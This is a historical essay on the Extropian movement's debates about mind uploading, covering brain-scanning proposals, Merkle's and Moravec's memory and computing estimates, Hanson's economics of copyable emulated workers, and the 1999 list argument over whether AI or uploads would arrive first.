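# Extropian debates over uploading, copying and the economics of emulated minds

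## Who were the Extropians, and what did they mean by uploading?

The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them libertarians, who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 and an e-mail list from 1991. They wanted to use technology to lengthen life, raise intelligence and overcome other limits of the human body. One of the ways they discussed was uploading, which meant recording the structure of a particular person's brain and running a working model of it on a computer. They called the model an upload, though later writers call it a whole brain emulation, or "em".

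Those who thought uploading was possible disagreed about whether it would arrive before AI from scratch, meaning machine intelligence that is not a model of anyone's brain. They also argued over which would be safer to build first, and whether the person who was scanned would be the person who woke up in the machine. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages if anyone with the money could copy a trained worker.

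Max More started *Extropy* with Tom Morrow and edited its 17 issues, the last in 1996. The title plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) defines extropy as the extent of a system's good qualities, including intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. The magazine's first subtitle was "Vaccine For Future Shock" and its later one was "Journal of Transhumanist Thought", according to *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017). Issue 10, from 1993, shows the mix of subjects. The index in Reboil's *Extropy* lists an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec called "Pigs in Cyberspace", an article on electronic cash by the programmer Hal Finney, one by More on remaking oneself, and one on molecular-scale computers.

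More also founded Extropy Institute, a membership organisation that held conferences and sponsored the list. *The Subculture*, a later account of the group, dates the founding to 1990, as the community grew to a couple of hundred people, but the magazine didn't announce the launch until issue 9, in 1992. Outsiders tended to notice the group's customs first. The Observer (1995) reported its T-shirts, special handshake and habit of taking new names. More was born Max O'Connor, and the early issues of the magazine use that name.

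The list's public archive begins in July 1996, five years after the list started. The main public evidence of what members said before then is the magazine and acknowledgements such as Hanson's, in which he thanks 22 people and says that many of the discussions took place on the list.

The gap was partly deliberate. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, explained that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so publishing them would need everyone's permission. More (1996) told the list that no archive existed for its first five years. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young list member and now one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, because More himself had kept practically all of it. His 1996 statement presumably meant that no archive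 was open to members. Giulio Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reprints a 2006 remark in which Finney still counted much of the early discussion as lost.

### Uploads, copies and backups

Hanson's article contains the clearest definition of an upload. Hanson imagines researchers who cannot write software as intelligent as a person, but who do understand the small parts of a brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. For each kind of part, they have a model of how its internal state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They take apart one person's brain, record every part with its state and connections, and run the combined models on a computer. If the models are good enough, the upload will respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain.

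Hanson compared this to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In his running example, a contract lawyer's upload can practise contract law from the day it starts, even though nobody has had to understand what legal skill consists of. The definition concerns behaviour, and Hanson accepted that some people would doubt whether such a model feels anything, but said it would act as if it did.

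Two methods of making a model from a brain recur throughout the debates. One is the destructive scan, which destroys the brain in the process of reading out its structure. The clearest example is slicing, in which a machine cuts the brain into thin sections and scans them. Joe Strout, who ran a website on uploading in the 1990s, described this method in *Uploading by the Microtome Procedure* (1997).

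Gradual replacement swaps a living brain for artificial parts piece by piece while the person stays awake. The standard picture comes from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). A robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient, connects the model to the surrounding tissue, and gives the patient a button that switches the model in and the neurons out. If pressing the button makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and repeats the process until no brain is left. Moravec also offered a quicker method "for the squeamish", a single scan from outside that leaves the original brain intact. This method produces a copy alongside the original, and he expected some readers to object that the real patient was still in the old body.

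Not everyone used "uploading" for all of these. In the Extropians' own *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues reserved the word for gradual replacement, a shift from "meat brain" to machine brain with no break in consciousness and no duplicate. They preferred "uploading" to the older "downloading" because the new hardware would have more capacity than the old. They traced the term to computer networks, where one uploads a file to a bigger machine. But uploading a file ordinarily leaves the original in place, so the analogy fits a scan that makes a duplicate better than it fits gradual replacement.

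Hanson's wider sense became the usual one. It leaves open whether the person survives the process, which the FAQ's sense settles in advance. It also allows for duplicates from the start. The FAQ's procedure only postpones them, because a mind moved into a computer by gradual replacement is still a program, and Moravec had already pointed out that its owner could load the same program into a second machine.

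In these debates, a copy is a second running instance made from an upload's stored state. A November 1996 reply on the list compared this to starting Microsoft Word twice on one computer, which puts two identical programs in memory, quite possibly in exactly the same state. Typing a sentence into one makes them differ. Copied minds would diverge similarly as their experiences differed. Hanson foresaw "a zoo of entities" of varying similarity and asked which of them one should send Christmas cards to.

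A backup is a stored state that is not running. Someone who makes a backup on Monday and dies in an accident on Friday can restart from it, with no memory of the days between. In 1986, Moravec imagined storing the state on magnetic tape. Hanson thought backups meant near immortality, at least for those who could pay.

### Why the idea appealed

Moravec's motive for uploading was fear of being left behind. He was certain that machines would overtake people in every field. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he pictured long-lived humans staring at ultra-intelligent machines that had to explain their discoveries "in baby-talk". He argued that genetic engineering would not close the gap, because improved humans would still be made of protein and neurons. Uploading would let people join the machines. Many Extropians had further reasons, which came from their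 existing interests.

Cryonics was one of them. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, in the hope that later technology can repair and revive them. Both cryonics and uploading depend on the premise that a person's memory and identity lie in the physical structure of the brain. Krieger and colleagues stated outright that the connections between neurons encode memory, belief, desire and self-awareness. If that is right, and if freezing preserves enough of the structure, scanning a frozen brain is another way to revive the person. Destroying the brain also matters less when the patient is already legally dead. Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if permission to dissect their brains proved easier to get, and suggested that such patients might want to record their consent.

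The two circles overlapped. More had founded an English cryonics organisation, later called Alcor-UK, according to the introduction to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010). Strout took most of the scanning methods in his *Nondestructive Uploading Procedures* (2002) from messages on a cryonics mailing list. Finney acted on the premise himself, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation froze him in August 2014. More, by then Alcor's chief executive, announced it to the Extropians list.

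Eric Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things atom by atom. According to the FAQ, such machines would supply the two things that uploading lacked: far better computers, and instruments fine enough to examine a nervous system without destroying it. They would also repair frozen patients, so a believer in molecular machines had little reason to regard uploading as a separate leap. But all these hopes then depended on one technology. The FAQ said that it might arrive in as little as ten years, and its author personally guessed 20 or 25, but those dates have passed without it. Even at the time, Strout (1995), in *Uploading by the Nanoreplacement Procedure*, asked how a machine smaller than a cell could take over from a neuron whose output fibre may be a metre long, and found no clear answer.

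The link with free markets was looser but shaped the debate more than the others did. Krieger and colleagues recommended ten books, including *Mind Children*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. They held that progress needs both variation and selection, so people must be free to try new things, and the things that fail must be allowed to fail. They were also interested in "agoric computing", a scheme in which programs buy processor time and storage from one another. An upload that earns a wage and rents its own hardware would be similar. Readers with these interests were ready to ask what a market in copyable workers would do. Hanson answered that copying would push wages down and subject human values to selection, which severely tested these readers' support for selection.

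### The main texts

The later arguments drew on few printed works, most of them short. Ross's article runs to five pages, Merkle's to four and Hanson's first to six, according to the references in Filiss's *Uploading*, an essay hostile to the idea.

- October 1988: Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children*, which brought the robot surgeon to a wide readership. More, still writing as Max O'Connor, reviewed it in the second issue of *Extropy*.
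- 1992: David Ross's "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" appeared in issue 9. Ross had tiny machines take the place of the neurons, so that his version too was a form of gradual replacement.
- 1993: Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had written a technical report at Xerox PARC on analysing neural structures on a large scale, published "Uploading Consciousness" in issue 11. It put figures on the memory and computing speed that a model of a brain would need.
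- 1994: Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* appeared in issue 13. He had nine years of AI research behind him, and he cited them for his impression that designing intelligence from scratch might prove one of the hardest tasks there is. Moravec, More and Finney had commented on drafts. A second article, "Lilliputian Uploads", followed in issue 14; the first had already worked out that an upload could inhabit a humanlike body about 7 millimetres tall.

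The argument is on record post by post from 1996. In a thread on uploading in early November of that year, David Musick (1996) asked whether the upload is really the person who went in or "some new person who only thinks they are the original". List members discussed uploading again in 1998, 1999 and 2001. John Clark and Lee Corbin were among the most persistent in arguing about identity and copies. Yudkowsky's chief opponent on what to build first was a member who signed himself den Otter. These exchanges are rougher than the articles, and people often answered an objection within hours of reading it. Readers who shared most of the magazine's assumptions steadily opposed its claims on the list.

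## How did they expect a brain to be scanned and run?

Hanson left most of the engineering of uploads to others. Moravec and David Ross proposed modeling and replacing a living brain one small piece at a time. Ralph Merkle worked out how to slice and photograph a dead brain, and how many microscopes this would take.

### Replacing a living brain

Moravec's robot surgeon has to find the structure and chemistry of each clump of neurons without damaging it. Moravec named high-resolution magnetic resonance, radio antennas and ultrasonic radar as the instruments for this. Before the patient presses the button, the surgeon runs a model of the clump on a nearby computer with the same inputs as the neurons, and the surgeon and patient check its accuracy while the neurons are still working normally. During the operation, the surgeon sometimes merges the models of several clumps into a single, more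 efficient program.

The early comparison is a better test than the button. A patient with about a hundred billion neurons would probably not notice if 100 of them stopped firing, so a bad model could pass the button test repeatedly. The procedure would also be slow. A hundred billion neurons make a billion clumps, so a surgeon who handled one per second would need more than 30 years.

The instruments did not exist either. In 1989 the best magnetic resonance image that Merkle could cite showed a single living cell at a resolution of 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but the finest nerve fibres are about 0.1 micron across. In a 2010 paper, excerpted in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), the philosopher David Chalmers still saw no non-destructive scanner of the necessary quality on the horizon.

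Ross replaced the surgeon with nanomachines. A doctor injects them into the bloodstream, and they travel to the brain and the sensory nerves, where they replace each neuron with an artificial structure. A program in each structure imitates the lost neuron and interacts with the neighbouring cells as the neuron did. The brain becomes data in a program, one synapse at a time. In the similar procedure that Strout described, each machine first monitors the inputs and outputs of its neuron until it can predict every response, and then kills the neuron and takes its place. Because the machines work from these observations, the procedure needs no scanner. But the length of a neuron's fibres would make it hard both to observe and to replace.

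Moravec made two more suggestions that needed no map of the neurons. One was a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that would watch its owner for a lifetime and learn to imitate him. The other was to connect a computer to the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had cut it to treat some forms of epilepsy, and the patients showed few obvious effects. The computer would be attached to the cut ends, pass messages between the halves while it learned to think like them, and take over their functions as the brain aged. Either machine would learn from a person's behaviour or brain traffic, so it might imitate the person well without being an upload in Hanson's sense.

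### Slicing a dead one

Merkle described his method in a 1989 Xerox PARC report, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*. He wanted a map of the brain for neuroscience, medicine and AI research. Biologists had already mapped every cell of a nematode worm, including its nervous system, by tracing microscope images manually. Merkle asked what it would take to do the same for a human brain by machine. He assumed only that existing equipment would keep improving, and did not rely on nanotechnology or other breakthroughs. Hanson later cited the report as evidence that uploading might be feasible.

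The operator first embeds the brain in a hard material and cuts it into about 70,000 slices, each 1 micron thick and roughly 14 by 18 centimetres. At the time, the largest slices of that thickness measured 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle proposed using a diamond knife in a machine built like a delicatessen meat slicer, with a flat plate to stop the block from bending. Large slices would also sag under their own weight in the microscope. He considered putting the laboratory in orbit but rejected this as too expensive, and chose to rest the slices on a slotted grid.

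Electron microscopes then photograph the slices. Merkle wanted a resolution of 0.01 micron, a tenth of the width of the finest fibres and enough to trace their outlines. At that resolution, a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains 1.3 x 10^21 voxels, the smallest cubes the scan can distinguish. Each slice is 100 voxels thick, so a single photograph would show all its layers on top of one another. The microscope therefore takes about 300 views from different angles, and a computer reconstructs the interior as a hospital CAT scanner does.

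Merkle calculated the number of microscopes from the number of electrons the scan would need. To measure a voxel's density to one part in 128, a microscope must send about 128^2, or 16,000, electrons through it. The extra views triple this to 48,000. The whole brain would need 6.2 x 10^25 electrons, and delivering them in three years would take a steady current of about 0.1 ampere. The best microscopes of the day produced a thousandth of that current, so Merkle budgeted for 1,000 of them at half a million dollars each.

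Each microscope would have 2.4 milliseconds to image each square of tissue 100 microns across. No mechanical stage could stop and start that quickly. Merkle suggested mounting the slices on a spinning disk and moving the electron beam with the tissue to keep the image steady.

In the last step, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations for every voxel. At 1989 prices the chips would have cost $340 billion, but he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold each decade, which would bring their cost down to $34 million after 20 years. He estimated that the whole project would cost under a billion dollars within one or two decades.

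The allowance for software was the weakest part of the budget, because nobody had yet written a program that could trace neural tissue without human help. A stain that darkened only the spaces between cells would have made tracing much easier, but the one laboratory that had produced such a stain did so by accident and could not repeat it. Merkle argued that computers would eventually be able to trace the tissue because human researchers had already done it.

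### How much memory, and how fast?

The raw images would fill about 10^22 bits, so Merkle planned to discard them and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its branches, type and connections. He put the number of synapses at 10^15 and allowed about 100 bits for each, which gives 10^17 bits. The number of neurons hardly affects the total, because these counts imply about 10,000 synapses per neuron.

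The figures in *Extropy* were higher. A summary of the magazine's contents, reproduced on Reboil, gives 10^18 bits of memory and 10^16 operations per second for an accurate model, presumably from Merkle's 1993 article. The summary is AI-generated and includes no working, but both numbers fit a count of 10^15 synapses. If each synapse fires about ten times a second, the brain performs 10^16 synapse operations per second. *Brain limits* (Merkle, 1989) proposed the synapse operation as the brain's equivalent of a computer's instruction. The 10^18 bits of memory would allow 1,000 per synapse, ten times as many as in the 1989 report. Merkle expected the computers of 2010 to 2020 to hold such a model in one cubic centimetre. A description of every atom would fill more than 100 litres.

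Hanson assumed 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits, so he needed a tenth of the speed and a thousandth of the memory. That much memory allows one bit per synapse by Merkle's count. The gap in speed is less serious than it looks, because one instruction need not correspond to one synapse operation, but the gap in memory is harder to close unless much of what a scan records turns out not to matter.

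In *After Life*, Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina rather than on a count of synapses. The retina has a million output fibres, each carrying about ten results per second. Computer vision programs already did similar work, and he estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that programmers can replace the neurons' method with a more efficient one. They could do so for the retina because they knew what it computes, but uploading is supposed to work without that knowledge.

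The estimates differ mostly because they assume different levels of detail. A list member who posted as hal (1999) collected some of Merkle's other figures in *Information content of the brain*. Recording every molecule would take 2 x 10^27 bits, which Merkle meant as an overestimate. The synapses of the cerebral cortex might need 10^13 bits, and long-term memory perhaps only 10^9.

That last figure agrees with Thomas Landauer's work, which *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes. Landauer found that people remembered about two bits per second, whether the material was words, pictures or music, which adds up to a little more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime. But his figure measures what people retain, and a model of a brain must also contain the machinery for seeing, speaking and reasoning. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec put the brain below 10^15 bits but allowed 10^18 for a person with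 a simulated body and surroundings.

Ross pointed out that processing speed mattered less than memory. A simple computer with enough memory could run a mind, though slowly, while one with too little would leave out part of the person.

### Hanson's 7-millimetre people

Hanson used the same numbers to calculate what body size would suit an upload. He posted the calculation, *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992), to the newsgroup sci.nanotech two years before his main article, and *Extropy* printed "Lilliputian Uploads" on two pages of issue 14. He thought the usual picture of uploads, as software in an arbitrary virtual world, repelled people. Tiny bodies would let uploads keep real trees and wooden houses, and there would still be physical work to do. He also suspected that a million slower minds would often be worth more than a single extremely fast one.

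The memory an emulated brain needs determines the size of its body. Hanson took his components from Drexler's designs for mechanical computers built atom by atom, in which one bit takes up 40 cubic nanometres, so 10^15 bits fill 0.04 cubic millimetres. He gave half the brain cavity to memory and half to processors, which makes the cavity 0.08 cubic millimetres. A human cavity of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 19 million times as large. The cube root of 19 million is about 266, so a six-foot person shrunk by that factor would be about 7 millimetres tall.

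Hanson assumed that the time a body takes to make a movement shrinks in proportion to its length, so a smaller body needs a faster mind. A leg 1/266 as long as a human's, with its foot moving at the same speed in metres per second, finishes its stride in 1/266 of the time. A mind running at human speed would be far too slow to control it.

Some 600 million of Drexler's processors fit into the other half of the cavity. At full speed they would run the mind about 640 times faster than a human brain, or 2.4 times faster than the body could use, and would give off 56 watts. In Hanson's formula the heat falls with the square of the processors' speed, so slowing them to match the body reduces it to about 10 watts. His 1994 article gives 16 watts, without showing the calculation, and rounds the speed to 260 times that of a human brain. A body of this size would weigh about 4 milligrams, which is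 why he said that it would glow like Tinkerbell.

The 1992 version adds formulas for readers' own estimates of a brain's memory and speed. The table applies these formulas to Hanson's figures, those in *Extropy*, and two others that Hanson quoted, from Moravec's *Mind Children* and an article by Schwartz in the journal *Daedalus*.

| Estimate | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Height of body | Speed of body compared with ours |
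|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^13 | 3 mm | 570 times |
| Hanson | 10^15 | 10^15 | 7 mm | 266 times |
| Schwartz | 10^17 | 10^18 | 32 mm | 57 times |
| *Extropy* summary | 10^18 | 10^16 | 68 mm | 27 times |

The height depends on the cube root of the memory, so a thousandfold error in the memory estimate changes the height only tenfold. The heat is much less certain. On Schwartz's figures, the 32-millimetre body would give off about 4,500 watts, more than a household oven. Hanson suggested reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information, but expected it to add roughly another factor of ten in overhead.

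He noted that with 0.4 x 10^15 bits, one of our days would last a year for the little people, as it does for anyone living near the poles. When list members speculated about humans the size of ants, Hanson (1998), in *Lilliputian Posthumians*, referred them to the article.

### From a map to a working brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, returned to these estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), giving a separate figure for each level of detail. A real-time model in which simplified neurons exchange pulses would need about 10^18 operations per second. Modelling the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches would raise this to 10^22. Adding the chemistry of the neuron's metabolism would raise it to 10^25. Even the lowest figure is 100 times the one in *Extropy* and 1,000 times Hanson's.

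Brain mapping has followed Merkle's plan fairly closely, but much later than he hoped. He thought that within perhaps a decade researchers could automatically analyse a cube of tissue 100 microns on a side, and he recommended the fruit fly as an early target. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and hundreds of people corrected its mistakes. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. That is 1,000 times the volume of Merkle's cube, but less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

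The 1990s writers underrated a different obstacle, working out from a dead brain's structure how the living one behaved. Merkle listed what a model would need, including the exact electrical behaviour of each synapse, the threshold at which each neuron fires, and the slower effects of chemicals that change a neuron's responses for minutes or hours. He hoped to infer all this from appearance and stains. Synapses that excite a neuron look different from those that inhibit it, synapses in trained sea snails had looked different from those in untrained ones, and some nerve poisons bind to particular channels and so show where they are. But he admitted that he treated function "all too briefly", and most of his detailed costing concerned structure. Hanson argued from the physics of the brain that good enough models of its parts must exist, but allowed that they might be hard to find.

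The nematode is the obvious test of brain emulation, since it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. A hostile blog post, *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), pointed out that nobody could yet model even this animal, and argued that no method of preserving or scanning tissue captures the tissue's chemical state. If so, spending more on microscopes would not solve the problem.

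Later work on the fly weakens the objection a little. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a running model from the fly's wiring, using one simple rule for every neuron and a prediction of whether each one excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. So wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But feeding is a reflex that flies largely share, and the model had no hormones and could not learn. An upload would have to reproduce what one person had learned, much of which probably lies in the strengths of individual synapses.

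Before slicing the mouse's brain to map its structure, the MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while it watched videos. They could then compare a neuron's activity with its connections in the map, much as Moravec's surgeon was supposed to check each model before removing the tissue.

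## Did they expect uploads before artificial intelligence?

The Extropians disagreed about whether uploads or AI would come first. Hanson thought uploads were rather likely to, because he expected intelligence to be very hard to design. Moravec expected machines to reach human ability through robotics. In 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that AI was about 20 years ahead of uploading, and den Otter used Yudkowsky's own assumptions to argue that the gap was much smaller.

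### Hanson's case for uploads

Hanson's forecast needs four premises:

- Designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever attempt.
- Computers will match the brain's processing power before anyone can program them to match its intelligence.
- Researchers can model the small parts of a brain without understanding how the whole is organised.
- Programmers can port software they don't understand, and a mind can move to a computer in the same way.

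Hanson gave little evidence that intelligence is so hard to design. In a footnote he called this his impression from nine years of AI research and added that many AI researchers disagreed. His argument also requires AI to be harder than uploading. He thought people would be slow to understand the brain because it is so complex, but that could delay uploads as much as AI. Uploads come first only if they require less understanding, which is why he needed the premises about small parts and porting.

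Hanson's better argument was that computers as powerful as a brain might exist long before programs that used them well. Software improves as well as hardware, and programmers in 1994 could do far more with a 30-year-old computer than its first owners could. He even suggested that the machines of 1994 might be good enough to run a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as an artificial contract lawyer, if someone could write the program.

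Hanson relied on physics to argue that the small parts of a brain could be modelled. Each part has a limited number of states and interacts mainly with its neighbours. Brains also keep working when slightly disturbed, so a model of a neuron can be a little wrong without ruining the model of the whole brain. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested in *The Emperor's New Mind* that quantum gravity effects acting across the brain might matter to thought. If so, a model built part by part would fail. Hanson found Penrose's suggestion extremely unlikely.

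Porting a mind then means translating an existing one instead of designing a new one. Researchers have to know the mind's "language", the rules by which each kind of brain part responds to its neighbours. Hanson expected them to learn these rules before they understood the brain's larger organisation.

He gave no dates and made the forecast conditional. His section on the subject is titled "If A.I. Is Hard". Towards the end, he advised readers to diversify their savings before uploads drove wages down, and noted that this would also protect them if AI came first.

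The order mattered to Hanson because uploads would be valuable for their labour. Without human-level AI, human labour would stay valuable however many computers people had, and uploads could do it. Investors would then pay to create uploads, and he dated the "dawn" of his scenario from when they began to do so. With loyal human-level AI, he thought, each person would be like the owner of a hundred slaves as skilled as himself, and would have hardly any reason to work. Uploads would then find little paid work either. If AI came first, the upload economy he described might never arise, and if it came later, at a competitive price, he expected it to end the upload era.

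### Does porting avoid the hard part?

In July 1999, list members argued about whether uploads would come before artificial intelligence. Billy Brown, a software engineer, thought uploading would be an enormous programming job. He estimated that even the simplest method, simulating every molecule, would take hundreds of millions of lines of complex code and about 10^36 instructions per second. A higher-level simulation would need less computing power but more code. A program that modelled the mind's abstract processes might run to 10^13 lines, more than people could ever write.

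Eugene Leitl replied that a program's length doesn't depend on the size of the system it simulates. If every cell in a grid follows the same rule, the program fits on a page, and a bigger grid only needs more processors. He also thought the brain was messy, and doubted that anyone could reduce it to elegant models, as Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky hoped to do with much of its circuitry. He proposed uploading a nematode worm to find out how much detail a model needed. He guessed that a cluster of 1,000 signal-processing chips would be enough.

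Leitl was right that the code could be short. The fly model that Shiu and colleagues built in 2024 uses one simple rule for every neuron. But a short program still needs the right rule, and the right values for each cell and connection. Computers much faster than Leitl's cluster have been common for years, yet no model reproduces the full range of a nematode's behaviour. The hardware could always handle the worm's 302 neurons, but researchers still don't know enough about how each one behaves to port them to a computer.

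Hanson's argument from stability has a limit here too. A brain may tolerate small random errors because they partly cancel out, but a model that leaves out a hormone makes the same kind of error in every cell the hormone affects. Hanson recognized this danger and expected that uploads with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

Finding the right details would therefore take trials, some of which might cause pain. A participant in the 1996 thread *Extropian Form Letter* thought ethical objections to exposing conscious beings to painful or horrifying experiences might slow the research. He was equally doubtful about AI, which in his view had made almost no progress despite predictions of breakthroughs since the 1950s.

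### Moravec's robots

Moravec also distrusted attempts to write out intelligence as a program, but he proposed a different solution. In May 1994, two months after the date on Hanson's article, Moravec (1994) compared three routes to a thinking machine in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

One approach Moravec described was to imitate nervous systems directly. He called this very slow, partly because examining a working brain is tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change that. Another approach was conventional AI, which had succeeded with some kinds of reasoning. Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces on a real board as well as an average person. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and do both superbly, while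 abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people do it badly. He guessed that reasoning was about a millionth of the problem.

He therefore favoured robotics. Engineers would add abilities to robots a few at a time, in roughly the order animals acquired them, and look to biology for hints. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade.

| Period | Instructions per second | Comparable brain | New ability |
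|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 10^9 | Reptile | Finding, handling and carrying everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 3 x 10^10 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 10^12 | Primate | Rehearsing an action in a simulation of the world |
| 2030–2040 | 3 x 10^13 | Human | Reasoning about that simulation |

His example of the last generation is a robot that hears that water is running in the bathtub. It adds the water to its simulation, predicts that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap. Reasoning comes last because reasoning programs need neat, labelled descriptions of the world, which only a robot that had mastered perception could supply.

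Moravec thought that emulating a brain would take a million personal computers of the day. Calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every 20 years for most of the century, and at that rate a single machine would have the same power in about 2034. Hanson agreed that the hardware was coming, but he expected people to copy what evolution had already produced, while Moravec expected them to repeat the course of evolution and thought they could do it in 40 years.

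### The dates in the 1999 thread

The list returned to the timing of AI and uploads in March 1999. In a message that den Otter quoted and answered, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a "seed AI" to transcend. A seed AI is one that can improve its own design, and to transcend is to become a superintelligence. He gave 2025 as the earliest date for a human to transcend first, and 2040 as the most realistic one.

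These later dates are for nanotechnology sophisticated enough for a human being to become the first Power, the list's word for an SI, and not just for a working upload. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more advanced nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, also from 1999, he gave a two-thirds probability that "Life As We Know It" would end between 2010 and 2025, and 95% that it would end between 2005 and 2040.

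In July den Otter proposed that a group of people should upload simultaneously, so that nobody would be at the mercy of an AI or of someone else's upload. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond human level in 2020 and uploading in 2040, but that the average person would not be able to upload until 2060. He marked the dates "CRNS", apparently short for "current rate, no singularity", meaning that progress would continue at its existing pace. On this timetable, he said, den Otter would have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology for 45 years and hold back AI for 40.

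Den Otter replied that he needed to wait only for the first uploads, not until uploading was available to the public, which cut the figures to 25 and 20 years. He had said in March that he did not expect uploading to become mainstream. He expected expensive prototypes in one or a few laboratories, followed soon by a singularity, unless AIs transcended first.

On 1 August Yudkowsky named Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* as his source for the 2040 date. According to him, it contained the estimate "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". He said that the gap between 2020 and 2040 was too large for any amount of plotting to reverse. He claimed only that AI was easier than uploading, not that it was easy.

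Four days later den Otter wrote that he could not find the estimate in Merkle's report. Merkle had expected the technology for mapping a brain to arrive within 10 to 20 years, without needing nanotechnology. Den Otter then took up another of Yudkowsky's claims, that almost everything Drexler had described would follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. If assemblers arrived in 2015, den Otter could not see why uploading should take another 25 years. He thought it could be feasible by 2020, at about the same time as AI.

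Yudkowsky conceded the same day, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (1999), that the estimate was not in the report, which was about a wiring diagram rather than uploading. He still seemed to recall a date of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology, but he did not know where he had read it.

He also gave a second timetable, counted from the invention of nanotechnology. He expected military weapons after three months, spaceships after six months, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four years. Uploading without destroying the brain, at kiosks in the local supermarket, would take about six years. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, as he expected, the first uploads would follow in 2019, a year before his date for AI.

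So den Otter had won the argument about dates. Yudkowsky did not say how much sooner AI would arrive once nanotechnology existed, but he presumably expected AI to speed up too. His case for AI first now depended on his reasons for thinking it would always stay ahead.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI first

Yudkowsky expected AI first, mainly because any laboratory able to upload people would already have more than enough computing power to create an AI. He wrote that even Leitl's genetic algorithm would transcend on a computer that could run thousands of uploads, and joked that even spreadsheets would. A genetic algorithm repeatedly makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps the ones that do best. He added that Douglas Lenat could simply rerun EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise its own.

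Hanson thought that people would have a powerful computer but not be clever enough to write the program for it, while Yudkowsky thought that enough power would let them find the program by a crude method. Evolution is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since it produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked. But evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet, and a computer that can run one brain, or even 6,000, can't repeat all of that.

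Yudkowsky also expected uploads to waste computing power. In *>H: Upgrading* (1999) he cited the neurologist William Calvin, who thought that an uploaded person would run into all kinds of problems. To avoid them, the model might have to simulate neurons "down to the last decimal", which Yudkowsky guessed would take about a thousand times as much computing as thought itself requires. An AI built from scratch could do without this extra computing. At Moravec's rate of improvement, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, the same as the gap between 2020 and 2040, though Yudkowsky never derived the gap this way.

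He further argued that people could not make a faithful upload without help from a mind beyond the human level, and that anyone who volunteered before an SI existed to supervise the procedure would be committing suicide. Den Otter proposed starting with animals, and thought human volunteers would be easy to find later, for instance among keen players of computer games. If researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, he argued, they could probably upload a human. Yudkowsky called this a big "if", and told him to go ahead and try but not to ask others to wait. He had already objected that uploading involved more than scanning, and asked how den Otter would test the upgrade from a human mind to an SI.

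The objection counted against den Otter because his plan depended on upgrading. It counts much less against Hanson, whose uploads only had to do a job as well as the people they came from. A lawyer's upload can read a contract without a redesigned mind. It does have to be faithful enough to stay sane and keep its skills, but apart from Calvin's doubts, Yudkowsky gave no separate reason why that should take superhuman help.

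Brown pointed out that upgrading would be difficult for the upload too. The appeal of porting is that it doesn't require understanding the program being ported, so nobody would understand the program the upload ran on. He expected that by the time a lone upload had made its first primitive improvement to itself, many others would have joined it. Yudkowsky agreed that upgrading would be difficult, but he thought that computers had much more speed relative to their memory than brains do, so a machine with enough memory for a mind would run it very fast. The first upload might experience days, or even years, in each second, which would give it a long time to work before others joined it.

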